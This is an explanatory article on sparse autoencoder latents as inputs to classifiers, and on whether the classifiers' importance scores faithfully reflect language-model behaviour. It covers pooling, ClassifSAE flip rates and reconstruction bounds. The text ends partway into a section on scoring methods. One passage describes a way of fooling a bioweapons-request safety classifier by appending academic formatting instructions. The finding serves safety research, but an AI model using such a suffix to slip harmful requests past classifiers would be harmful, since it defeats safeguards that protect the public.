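# Do importance scores from classifiers on sparse autoencoder features explain model behaviour?

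## What a classifier on sparse features is, and what its scores could explain

A large language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token, called the model's activation at that token and layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The coefficients often track recognisable things in the text, such as a date or a word of praise, and researchers train small classifiers on them. A classifier might predict whether an answer contains made-up information, whether a request is harmful or whether a film review is positive.

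Much of the method's appeal is that a list of the classifier's most important inputs looks like an explanation, because the classifier is simple and many of its inputs come with a description in words. People already act on such lists. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports a classifier that detects invented transcripts in the speech recogniser Whisper. The paper uses the classifier's averaged coefficients as importance scores to choose which parts of the recogniser's activations to alter. *HalluSAE* (2026), on hallucination in language models, presents scores on 100 SAE features as "precise, mechanistic attribution of hallucination to individual features". Whether the scores support that claim depends on what they measure.

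### From text to score

The obvious inputs for a readable classifier would be the model's own neurons, but single neurons tend to respond to a jumble. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect that the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, which works as long as few features are present at once. An SAE tries to undo the packing. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, its encoder computes

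$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

and its decoder writes the activation back as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Each index $i$ is one latent. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the latent's activation on that token, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. $W_e$, $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent's activation can be exactly zero. Training minimises the squared size of the reconstruction error $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on most tokens. Newer designs use other methods to do this. Top-k SAEs keep only the $k$ largest values, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent (surveyed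 by Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Bricken and colleagues rewrote 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

The training objective does not depend on how the language model later uses $\mathbf{x}$. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the model's output can then serve as an independent check. It also means that a latent can summarise an activation neatly but have little effect on the model's output.

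After training, a latent has only an index number to identify it. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which the latent activates most strongly and writes a description of what they have in common.

A classifier of whole texts then needs one vector per text, where the SAE supplies one per token. Some researchers use only the last token. Others pool, taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, $z_i = \max_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$. The classifier that takes these numbers as inputs is a stacked classifier, since it sits on top of the SAE, which sits on top of the language model. In the commonest form, logistic regression, it computes the log-odds of a class label such as "positive":

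$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_i w_i z_i .$$

An importance score measures how much a latent mattered to the classifier, either for one prediction (a local score) or over a dataset (a global score).

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a detector that has every layer of this stack. It flags answers that contradict or go beyond the documents a language model was supposed to rely on. The detector pools each latent's activations by taking their maximum, keeps the latents that carry the most information about the class label, passes each one through its own learned curve and adds up the results. Each prediction therefore splits exactly into one contribution per latent. With Llama2-7B, RAGLens reached an AUC of 0.84 on one benchmark, meaning that it ranks a random unfaithful answer above a random faithful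 one 84% of the time. GPT-5 wrote the latents' descriptions, using 24 activating cases for each. It described latent 22790 of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, as "unsupported numeric/time specifics". The curve for this latent rises, so the detector is more likely to flag an answer as hallucinated when the latent fires more strongly.

### One prediction, worked through

Real sentiment classifiers of this kind have too many inputs to trace by hand. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used 512 latents from a 70-million-parameter model and classified 77.4% of the training examples correctly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) trained a logistic regression on all 32,768 latents from one layer of GPT-2 Small. About 1,400 of them kept a non-zero weight, and accuracy on film reviews was 76.1%.

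Three latents are enough to show the arithmetic for an invented classifier with $b = 0.1$ and the review "The plot drags, but what a gorgeous film!!!"

| Description of latent | Pooled activation | Average over training reviews | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Complaint | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +2.0 |

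The log-odds are $0.1 + 1.8 - 1.8 + 2.4 = 2.5$, a probability of 0.92 that the review is positive. A review with average activations would have log-odds of 0.2, a probability of 0.55. The features' contributions add up to the gap of 2.3, and each is $w_i(z_i-\mu_i)$, the weight times the difference between the activation and its average $\mu_i$. For linear models, this product is also one version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out credit (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*).

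The averages are the baseline from which these contributions are measured. With a baseline of zero, the same classifier and review would give contributions of +1.8, −1.8 and +2.4, and the complaint latent would look as important as the praise latent.

### Classifier, language model, world

The +2.0 for exclamation marks explains the classifier's output. If that latent moves from 3.0 back to its average of 0.5 and the others stay the same, the log-odds fall from 2.5 to 0.5 and the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.62. You can check this with the three weights, without running the language model.

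Xie and Al-Moubayed measure the language model's own response to the review at the end of the text, as the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". A logit is the raw score the model gives a candidate next word. Testing whether a latent affects that difference requires changing the latent while the model runs. Ablation sets the latent's activation to zero, or to its mean, and the later layers then run on the edited activation. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction, so that $\mathbf{x}$ becomes $\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{d}_i$. In both cases the result is the change in the model's output. Passing an activation through an imperfect SAE changes the output even without an edit, so Xie and Al-Moubayed compare against an unedited pass through the SAE. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, leave the reconstruction error in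 place and apply only the edit.

Suppose that "wonderful" leads "awful" by 1.4 after the invented review. Ablating the praise latent cuts the lead to 0.6, and ablating the complaint latent raises it to 2.1. Ablating the exclamation latent leaves it at 1.4, because the later layers do not use that direction to choose between the two words. The exclamation latent's score of +2.0 is therefore correct as a measure of its contribution to the classifier, but wrong as a measure of its effect on the language model's choice. The classifier learned its weights from class labels, and enthusiastic reviewers often use exclamation marks, but the fitting procedure did not involve the model's later layers.

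Guo and colleagues illustrate the same mismatch with a real case, which they picked after the fact. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a statistical importance measure ranked first for the task barely changed that probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

A score might also be meant to explain what the class labels describe, such as what makes a request dangerous or how machine prose differs from human prose. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that separates human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 and fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, a real difference in the dataset that explains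 almost nothing about machine prose.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic report a more worrying example in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Their classifier for requests about biological weapons had a large coefficient towards "harmless" on a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as requests for 2,000 words and italic headers. When they appended such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three wordings each, the classifier rated almost all of the 900 results as harmless. The coefficient described the classifier accurately enough to guide an attack, even though formatting instructions don't make a dangerous request harmless. The same suffixes also fooled a classifier trained on raw activations, which suggests that the fault lay in the training data and that the latents only made it visible.

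Which of these is more useful depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues contrast a refused loan applicant, who needs to know how the bank's own classifier works, with a biologist, who cares about genes rather than any particular classifier. In their loan data, the better ranking for the applicant gave credit only to features the classifier uses. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the better ranking for the biologist spread credit across genes that vary together. Users of stacked classifiers often want to explain the language model underneath instead. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) move closer to this by training their classifier to reproduce the language model's own predictions instead of external class labels. The scores then at least relate to the language model's behaviour, though the team still ablates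 latents to find out which ones change it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge will rely on it.

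Two of their rules apply to stacked classifiers. The first is that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reasons would not need the explanation. The second is that correct answers cannot test it either, because an explanation of a wrong prediction should be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verifying like any other, and it is an easy claim to make about a short weighted sum of described latents. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

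Their definition assumes a single model, but here there are two. A score is faithful to the classifier if it correctly describes how the classifier's output depends on a latent, and faithful to the language model if it correctly describes how the language model's behaviour depends on that latent. The exclamation latent's score is faithful to the classifier but not to the language model. That score looks odd enough to make a reader suspicious. If the praise latent had scored +2.0 instead, the score could have been just as wrong about the language model, but hardly anyone would have thought to run an ablation.

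### Where an explanation can break

An explanation such as "the model took this review as positive because it registered praise" depends on the dictionary having a latent for praise. Human concepts often spread over several latents (feature splitting), and a general latent can fail to fire where a more specific one fires instead (absorption). Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that does not fire on "short". They also report that SAEs trained from different random seeds often share fewer than half their latents. Some of the information may also be missing from the latents. In the bioweapons work, a classifier trained on the reconstruction error alone did about as well as one trained on latents. The team did not pursue the result, but guessed that the sparsity penalty shrinks the latents' activations and leaves remnants of every feature in the error.

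When latents fire together, quite different sets of weights can predict equally well, and even with the weights fixed, scoring methods divide the credit differently. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of mortality without body mass index as an input. One version of the Shapley value still assigned importance to body mass index, because it correlates with the inputs the model did have.

A latent's description can be wrong even when its score is correct. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picks out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Even a description that fits the activating texts only explains when the latent fires, and the standard in *Towards Monosemanticity* is that its downstream effects make sense too.

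A feature can predict a behaviour without causing it. Ravichander and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, conclude that a classifier trained on a model's internal representations cannot determine whether the model needs the property it detects. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a common hope that linear classifiers are simple enough to reveal only features the model uses. Guo and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. A linear classifier on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but steering along that coordinate does not change the output. Interventions settle whether changing a coordinate affects the output, but they have limits too. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering only as evidence that a direction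 influences behaviour, because the edit may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

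## Choosing what the classifier predicts and what it sees

Before computing an importance score, researchers must choose what the classifier predicts, which tokens it uses, how it encodes each latent's activation and what kind of function it fits. They usually pick whatever gives the best accuracy, but each choice also changes what a score means.

### Whose answers the classifier copies

A classifier trained on external class labels learns to reproduce them, including their mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues found this with CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in Gemma-2-9B fired strongly on "He will can go", which is labelled grammatical in CoLA. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the CoLA label on 25% of them. On those sentences, a classifier using only that latent agreed with the vote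 more often than one using 128 latents, and both agreed with it more often than logistic regression on raw activations. All three were trained on CoLA's labels, so a likely reason is that classifiers with more weights can learn more of the labelling errors. The 128-latent classifier's importance scores would then partly reflect those errors.

If the aim is to explain why the language model answered as it did, its own output is a better target, and Le Bail and colleagues use it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses no stacked classifier and ranks latents by the model's predictions and errors on the texts that activate them. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) keep external class labels but drop the texts on which the model disagrees with them. For spam detection, they ask the model whether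 an email is spam and compare the logits of "Yes" and "No". The labels match the model's answers on the remaining emails, although Tyagi and Heimersheim note that their lenient cut-off also admits emails on which the model is nearly undecided.

Even a classifier that predicts the model's behaviour well may not explain it. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, predicted whether the instruction-tuned, 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would answer factual questions correctly. Latents from the separate 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did nearly as well as the larger model's own latents, and sometimes better. No latent in the small model can have caused an answer from the large one. Presumably both models represent similar properties of a question and its accompanying text, and those properties predict success whichever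 model's latents the classifier uses. Even if the importance scores of the small model's latents described the classifier perfectly, they couldn't show how the large model produced its answers.

### One number per latent

In a model that reads from left to right, the last token's activation can draw on the whole text, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues use it. Importance scores are also easier to test when all the classifier's inputs come from this one activation, because it is clear where to ablate a feature.

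Max pooling, by contrast, takes each latent's highest value, and these values can come from different tokens. In the invented review from the previous section, the praise latent might peak on "gorgeous", the complaint latent on "drags" and the exclamation latent at the very end. The classifier then receives a combination of values that never occurred together in any single activation of the language model. The praise latent's score of +0.9 also doesn't specify whether an ablation test should remove the latent only at its peak or at every token, and the two edits can have different effects.

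The pooling method also affects what counts as strong evidence. A latent that fires at 2.0 on one token and a latent that fires at 2.0 on five tokens both have a maximum of 2, but their sums are 2 and 10. *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses latents to match search queries with documents, found that summing worked slightly but consistently better than max pooling and attributed this to the repeated weaker activations that the maximum discards. But a sum tends to grow with the length of the text, so a latent can look important because long texts happen to belong to one class. A mean avoids that but dilutes a feature that appears on only a few tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling methods on texts about companies' environmental, social and governance records. Using the last token was most accurate for the environmental task and max pooling for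 the other two, so no method was best for all three.

Some researchers then binarise the pooled value. Gallifant and colleagues sum a latent's activations over the text and replace the sum with 1 if it exceeds 1, and with 0 otherwise. This makes explanations easier to read, because each latent is either on or off and its weight is the full change in log-odds from switching it on. But a latent can fire and still count as off. One that fires at 0.3 on four tokens reaches 1.2 and counts as on, while one that fires once at 0.9 counts as off. In the invented review, all three latents would be on, and the row of exclamation marks would count for no more than a single one that crossed the threshold.

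The evidence on whether binarising helps is mixed. Gallifant and colleagues found that it matched their best alternative, which kept only the strongest latents on each token, and took less compute. Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same threshold of 1 after max pooling and got worse results than with continuous values. Gallifant and colleagues had instead summed over tokens, and a sum over many tokens crosses that threshold more easily than a maximum does.

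Most classifiers are also trained on only some of the latents, and the rest get no importance score, whatever their role in the language model. Kantamneni and colleagues keep the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim use the same rule but warn that it may favour latents with large activations over latents with smaller activations that separate the classes better. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by ranking latents on the mutual information between the class label and whether the latent fires at all. Gallifant and colleagues found that the 20 latents with the largest class differences were not the 20 that mattered most to a classifier trained on every latent, so a top-20 list depends on how its latents were selected.

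The last choice is the function that maps activations to a prediction. In logistic regression, each extra unit of a latent's activation changes the log-odds by the same amount. In an additive model such as RAGLens, the effect can vary with the activation level. For example, a latent might raise the prediction up to a point, after which more activation makes no difference. A single global importance score can hide this pattern.

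With a decision tree, even a latent's own contribution becomes unclear. Suppose a tree classifies a review as positive if the praise latent is above 1 and the complaint latent is below 1. The invented review has praise at 2.0 and complaint at 1.5, so the tree classifies it as negative, and changing the praise latent alone can't alter that. If the complaint latent were 0.5 instead, the praise latent would determine the outcome. How much credit each latent gets therefore depends on a further rule for dividing it. Trees may predict better when latents interact, but each latent's contribution is less ambiguous in logistic regression and additive models.

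### ClassifSAE: training the dictionary with the classifier

Most stacked classifiers use an SAE that someone else trained on general text. In ClassifSAE, Le Bail and colleagues instead train the SAE and the classifier together on the texts of the classification task. They start with a language model that already classifies texts. For each text, they record one activation $\mathbf{h}$ near the end of the network and the class $\hat{y}$ that the model predicts. In models that generate text, the activation comes from the token just before the answer.

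A top-k SAE with $k=10$ learns to rebuild $\mathbf{h}$. A linear classifier $g$ sees only a designated subset of the latents, $\mathbf{z}_{\text{class}}$, and learns to reproduce $\hat{y}$ from them. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared distance of $\mathbf{h}$ from the batch average, plus a term that keeps latents from going permanently silent. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy between $g(\mathbf{z}_{\text{class}})$ and $\hat{y}$, which is large when the classifier gives the model's answer a low probability. The third term stops latents from firing on everything:

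$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_j \sum_{i \notin \mathcal{I}_j} |z_i^j| .$$

Here $z_i^j$ is the activation of latent $j$ on text $i$, and $\mathcal{I}_j$ is the set of the 10% of texts in the batch that activate the latent most. With batches of 500, the penalty applies only to a latent's activations outside its top 50 texts.

The classification loss has a hundred times the weight of the reconstruction loss. Because the predicted classes shape the latents, ablating the latents is a less independent check than it is with an ordinary SAE. The check is still partly independent because training never runs the language model's later layers, and ablating a latent can show that it has no effect on them.

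#### Recovery accuracy and flip rates

Le Bail and colleagues first test whether the latents retain the decision. Let $F$ stand for the layers after the one that supplies $\mathbf{h}$. Recovery accuracy is the share of texts for which the model predicts the same class from the reconstruction as from the original activation:

$$\text{RAcc} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max F(\mathbf{h}_i) = \arg\max F(\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i)\big].$$

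For this test they set every latent outside $\mathbf{z}_{\text{class}}$ to zero, so at most 20 latents have to carry the decision.

They then ablate one latent at a time and record how often the predicted class flips. The global flip rate averages over all texts, and the conditional flip rate only over texts that activate the latent. Setting a latent to zero where it is already zero changes nothing, so the global rate equals the conditional rate times the share of texts on which the latent fires. If a latent fires on 1% of texts and ablating it flips the predicted class on half of those, its conditional rate is 50% and its global rate is 0.5%. The conditional rate is more informative for explaining a single prediction because it measures the latent's effect when it is active. The low global rate is also correct as a description of how much the latent affects the model's behaviour over the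 whole dataset.

The team tested seven language models on four datasets: news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB), offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. The methods used for comparison included a plain top-k SAE, with a logistic regression to pick the relevant latents afterwards, and HI-Concept. HI-Concept learns directions with a different kind of network, and its training includes random ablations and so directly rewards directions that change the model's output. The table gives percentages averaged over the four datasets.

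| Language model | Flip rate, plain SAE | Flip rate, ClassifSAE | Flip rate, HI-Concept | RAcc, plain SAE | RAcc, ClassifSAE | RAcc, HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110M) | 2.0 | 9.9 | 29.7 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 99.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (304M) | 3.4 | 14.0 | 33.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| Pythia (410M) | 2.0 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 99.4 |
| Pythia (1B) | 4.3 | 14.9 | 16.8 | 98.1 | 95.9 | 99.5 |
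| GPT-J (6B) | 9.0 | 12.0 | 26.2 | 94.5 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 11.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 91.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | 16.0 | 17.6 | 7.3 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 98.3 |

All the flip rates in the table are conditional. ClassifSAE beats the plain SAE on six of the seven models, by a wide margin on the small ones and hardly at all on Llama. It beats HI-Concept only on Llama. Le Bail and colleagues describe ClassifSAE and HI-Concept as on a par for the largest models, but this overstates ClassifSAE's performance on Mistral. Individual results also vary widely around the averages. On film reviews, HI-Concept's rate is 59.3% and ClassifSAE's is 2.1% with GPT-J, while with Llama the rates are 0.5% and 22.3%. ClassifSAE has a higher rate than HI-Concept in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Every figure comes from a single training seed, so small differences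 are weak evidence.

Using the conditional rate also affects the ranking. On Llama, ClassifSAE's latents fire on about 10% of texts and the plain SAE's on about 42%. Multiplying these averages by the flip rates gives rough global rates of 1.8% for ClassifSAE and 6.7% for the plain SAE, which reverses the order. However, ClassifSAE's latents are more specific than HI-Concept's, in that texts that activate the same latent are more similar to one another, as measured by a separate sentence-embedding model.

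A high flip rate can also indicate a poor reconstruction. The test compares predictions from the full reconstruction and from the reconstruction with one latent removed, and does not use the original activation. On tweet sentiment with Llama, the plain SAE has a flip rate of 28.8%, but its recovery accuracy is only 70.5%. Many of those reconstructed activations may lie close to a boundary between classes, where removing almost any latent would change the predicted class.

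#### The comparison that is missing

These figures show that the latents affect the language model's predictions on average, but not that the latents with the largest scores affect them most. The team has both a joint classifier weight and a measured ablation effect for every latent in $\mathbf{z}_{\text{class}}$, but never compares the two. In an appendix experiment on Pythia-1B and AG News, the team removes growing shares of the latents belonging to a class, and accuracy falls. This experiment doesn't use the classifier's weights either, because average activations determine both which latents belong to each class and the order in which they are removed.

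In one of the paper's examples, Pythia-1B assigned a report on an Olympic basketball game to world news instead of sport. Three latents were active, two associated with sport and one with world news, and the world-news latent responded strongly to the agency tag "(AFP) AFP". Le Bail and colleagues conclude that this latent led the model to its answer. That may well be right, but their evidence shows only which words in the text activated the latent. An ablation on that report would have tested whether the latent affected the model's answer.

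### Do latents predict better than raw activations?

If an SAE separates an activation into meaningful parts, a classifier should learn more easily from the latents than from the raw activation, especially when data are scarce or noisy. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, from front-page headlines to logical entailment, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. They trained logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents at the last token and compared them with five methods that use raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

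Picking the best of many classifiers by test score would favour whichever side had more entries. The team therefore imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who picks one by its score on validation data before looking at the test data. They compared test results with and without stacked classifiers in the quiver. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked a stacked classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them slightly lowered average performance. The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and corrupted up to half of the class labels, but the latents still had no consistent advantage.

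Stacked classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on test texts translated into French. Its description mentions living rooms and parlours in general, and its English performance would not have revealed the drop in French.

Gallifant and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested three Gemma 2 models on tasks such as detecting toxic language and attempts to bypass safety training. They summed and binarised all the latents and obtained macro F1 scores (which balance false alarms against missed cases and average over the classes) above 0.8. This beat word counts and logistic regression on raw activations. But the latents came from every token and the raw activations only from the last one, so the comparison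 can't separate the benefit of using latents from the benefit of reading the whole text.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much pooling across tokens can matter on 60 of their datasets. Stacked classifiers on the last token's latents beat the raw-activation methods 2.2% of the time, and max-pooling the latents raised that to 19.6%. For a fair comparison, the team then trained a classifier on raw activations that learns how much weight to put on each token, and the latents' win rate fell to 8.7%. They suspect a similar problem in Anthropic's work on harmful requests, which max-pooled the raw activations one dimension at a time, a method that performed badly when Kantamneni and colleagues tested it.

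Gallifant and colleagues also report closer results in their appendix than in their headline. For toxic language in several languages, they compare latents with raw activations 12 times across layers and model versions. Latents score higher in seven comparisons, lower in four and the same in one, and no gap exceeds 0.014. At the middle layer of the 9B model, for example, latents score 0.794 on texts in their original languages and raw activations score 0.792. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, are more cautious about reconciling the two papers. They accept that weak baselines inflate the latents' advantage, but note that the papers also differ in data, feature selection and classifier.

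Later results favour the sceptics. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) concludes from eight text-classification datasets that SAE latents at best match raw activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so it can check the latents against them. Classifiers on the raw activations detected those features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88, so the SAE only imperfectly recovered features that were detectable in the activations.

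A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable when the goal is explanation, since raw activations have no descriptions to read. Low accuracy is a bigger problem, because the scores then explain a classifier that doesn't track the behaviour of interest. High accuracy avoids this, but it shows only that the selected latents carry information about the target. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separates each of three AG News topics from the rest with an AUC of about 0.99. The same latent separates short texts from long ones perfectly, so they conclude that it classifies by length. A classifier built on it would be nearly perfect on that dataset without explaining anything about news.

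High accuracy also does not establish which latents matter. Gallifant and colleagues compared the 20 latents most useful for detecting toxic language in different languages. Lists from different languages often shared only 6% to 26% of their combined entries, yet a classifier trained on English reached an F1 of 0.888 on Russian.

### What the latents leave out

The language model's later layers normally receive both the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, but a stacked classifier receives only the latents. If the model relies on something in $\mathbf{e}$, no latent's importance score can reflect it, and the list of scores will not reveal the omission.

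Part of the error comes from a mismatch between the SAE and its data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a single domain explain 15% to 20% more of the variance in the activations than general-purpose SAEs for the same models. Training the SAE on the task's own texts, as Le Bail and colleagues do, is therefore a reasonable precaution.

The error also affects ablations. Their flip test runs the model on $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, so it measures a latent's effect in a model that has already lost $\mathbf{e}$. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the edit that avoids this. If $D$ is the matrix of latent directions and an ablation changes the latents from $\mathbf{z}$ to $\mathbf{z}'$, the edited activation is

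$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + D(\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z}),$$

which leaves everything else in $\mathbf{h}$ alone.

How much the error matters depends on what the later layers do with it, so researchers often feed the model the reconstruction and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The usual summary is the share of loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{CE_{\text{recon}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}} .$$

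$CE$ is the average cross-entropy on the next token, and $CE_{\text{zero}}$ is its value when the activation is set to zero. A value of 1 doesn't show that the reconstruction preserved the model's behaviour, because the average loss can stay the same when the model predicts some texts better and others worse. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that reaches 1.03. The language model predicted text better from the reconstruction than from its own activations, so the reconstruction had changed its behaviour.

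### A certificate for the reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use this kind of measurement to guarantee an upper limit on the original model's loss. They ask whether the reconstruction preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour for that limit to be useful. Their loss is the average number of bits needed per token. They average the model's predictions with a uniform guess, which keeps the loss within a range of width $\Delta$, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

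They first run the SAE on a set of calibration texts and collect every latent that fires into a pool $G$. The stand-in for the model, $h_G$, uses the reconstruction and only latents from the pool. The original model $M$ then satisfies

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta .$$

$R$ is the expected loss on new text. The gap $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model running on the full reconstruction. Because the differences are absolute, a text on which the reconstruction improves the loss also adds to $\epsilon$, as the *ScopeSAE* effect would. The last term covers new texts that need a latent from outside the pool. These occur with probability $\eta$, and each can shift the loss by at most $\Delta$.

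All three quantities come from a finite sample of $N$ texts, so the full bound adds a margin for sampling error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true loss lies below the measured terms plus

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\Big(2\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(6/\delta)}\Big) .$$

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 texts and 95% confidence, the bound is $6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 \approx 7.92$ bits. The original model's measured loss is 5.29 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits.

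The results vary sharply with the layer. The bounds in this table leave out the margin for sampling error, so they are the best achievable with any amount of data.

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Loss of stand-in (bits) | Gap $\epsilon$ (bits) | Bound (bits) | Same most likely next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
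| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

Reconstructions at early layers fail partly because they are less accurate and partly because later layers amplify the error. This is a problem for stacked classifiers, which often take their input from the middle layers. Gallifant and colleagues got their best results from middle layers, and Kantamneni and colleagues found layer 16 slightly the best for raw activations in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, no amount of data makes the bound informative. The pattern may not be general, since the basic bound hardly varied by layer in GPT-2 Small. The test also put Llama at a disadvantage, because it kept only 64 active latents per token, while the SAE was designed to use 192.

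However, an informative bound is an easy standard to meet. Layer 20 meets it even though the reconstruction changes the model's most likely next token almost two-thirds of the time. The bound is also looser than necessary for describing the model, whose loss can be measured directly. In practice, the bound is roughly the original loss plus twice the damage from reconstruction, because the stand-in's loss already includes that damage and the gap adds it again. The bound is useful for putting reconstruction error on a scale and showing where the error comes from.

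For a stacked classifier, recovery accuracy on its own task is a more direct check of the reconstruction than average loss on web text. A reconstruction might lose much of the information the model needs to predict the next word but keep what it needs to tell sport from business, or the reverse.

Neither measure validates individual latents, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate does not cover their meaning or causal role. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) suggests that this exclusion matters in practice. It compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B to test how well the combined effects of latents explain the model's behaviour. Larger reconstruction errors were not associated with more mistakes about the direction of a combined effect, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 across three behaviours.

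## Computing importance scores, and why methods disagree

Researchers commonly score the inputs of a stacked classifier in one of five ways. Four of the five give identical numbers on a logistic regression but different numbers on a nonlinear classifier. Even with a linear classifier, the choice of baseline and the way of averaging over texts can change the ranking of the inputs.

### Five formulas

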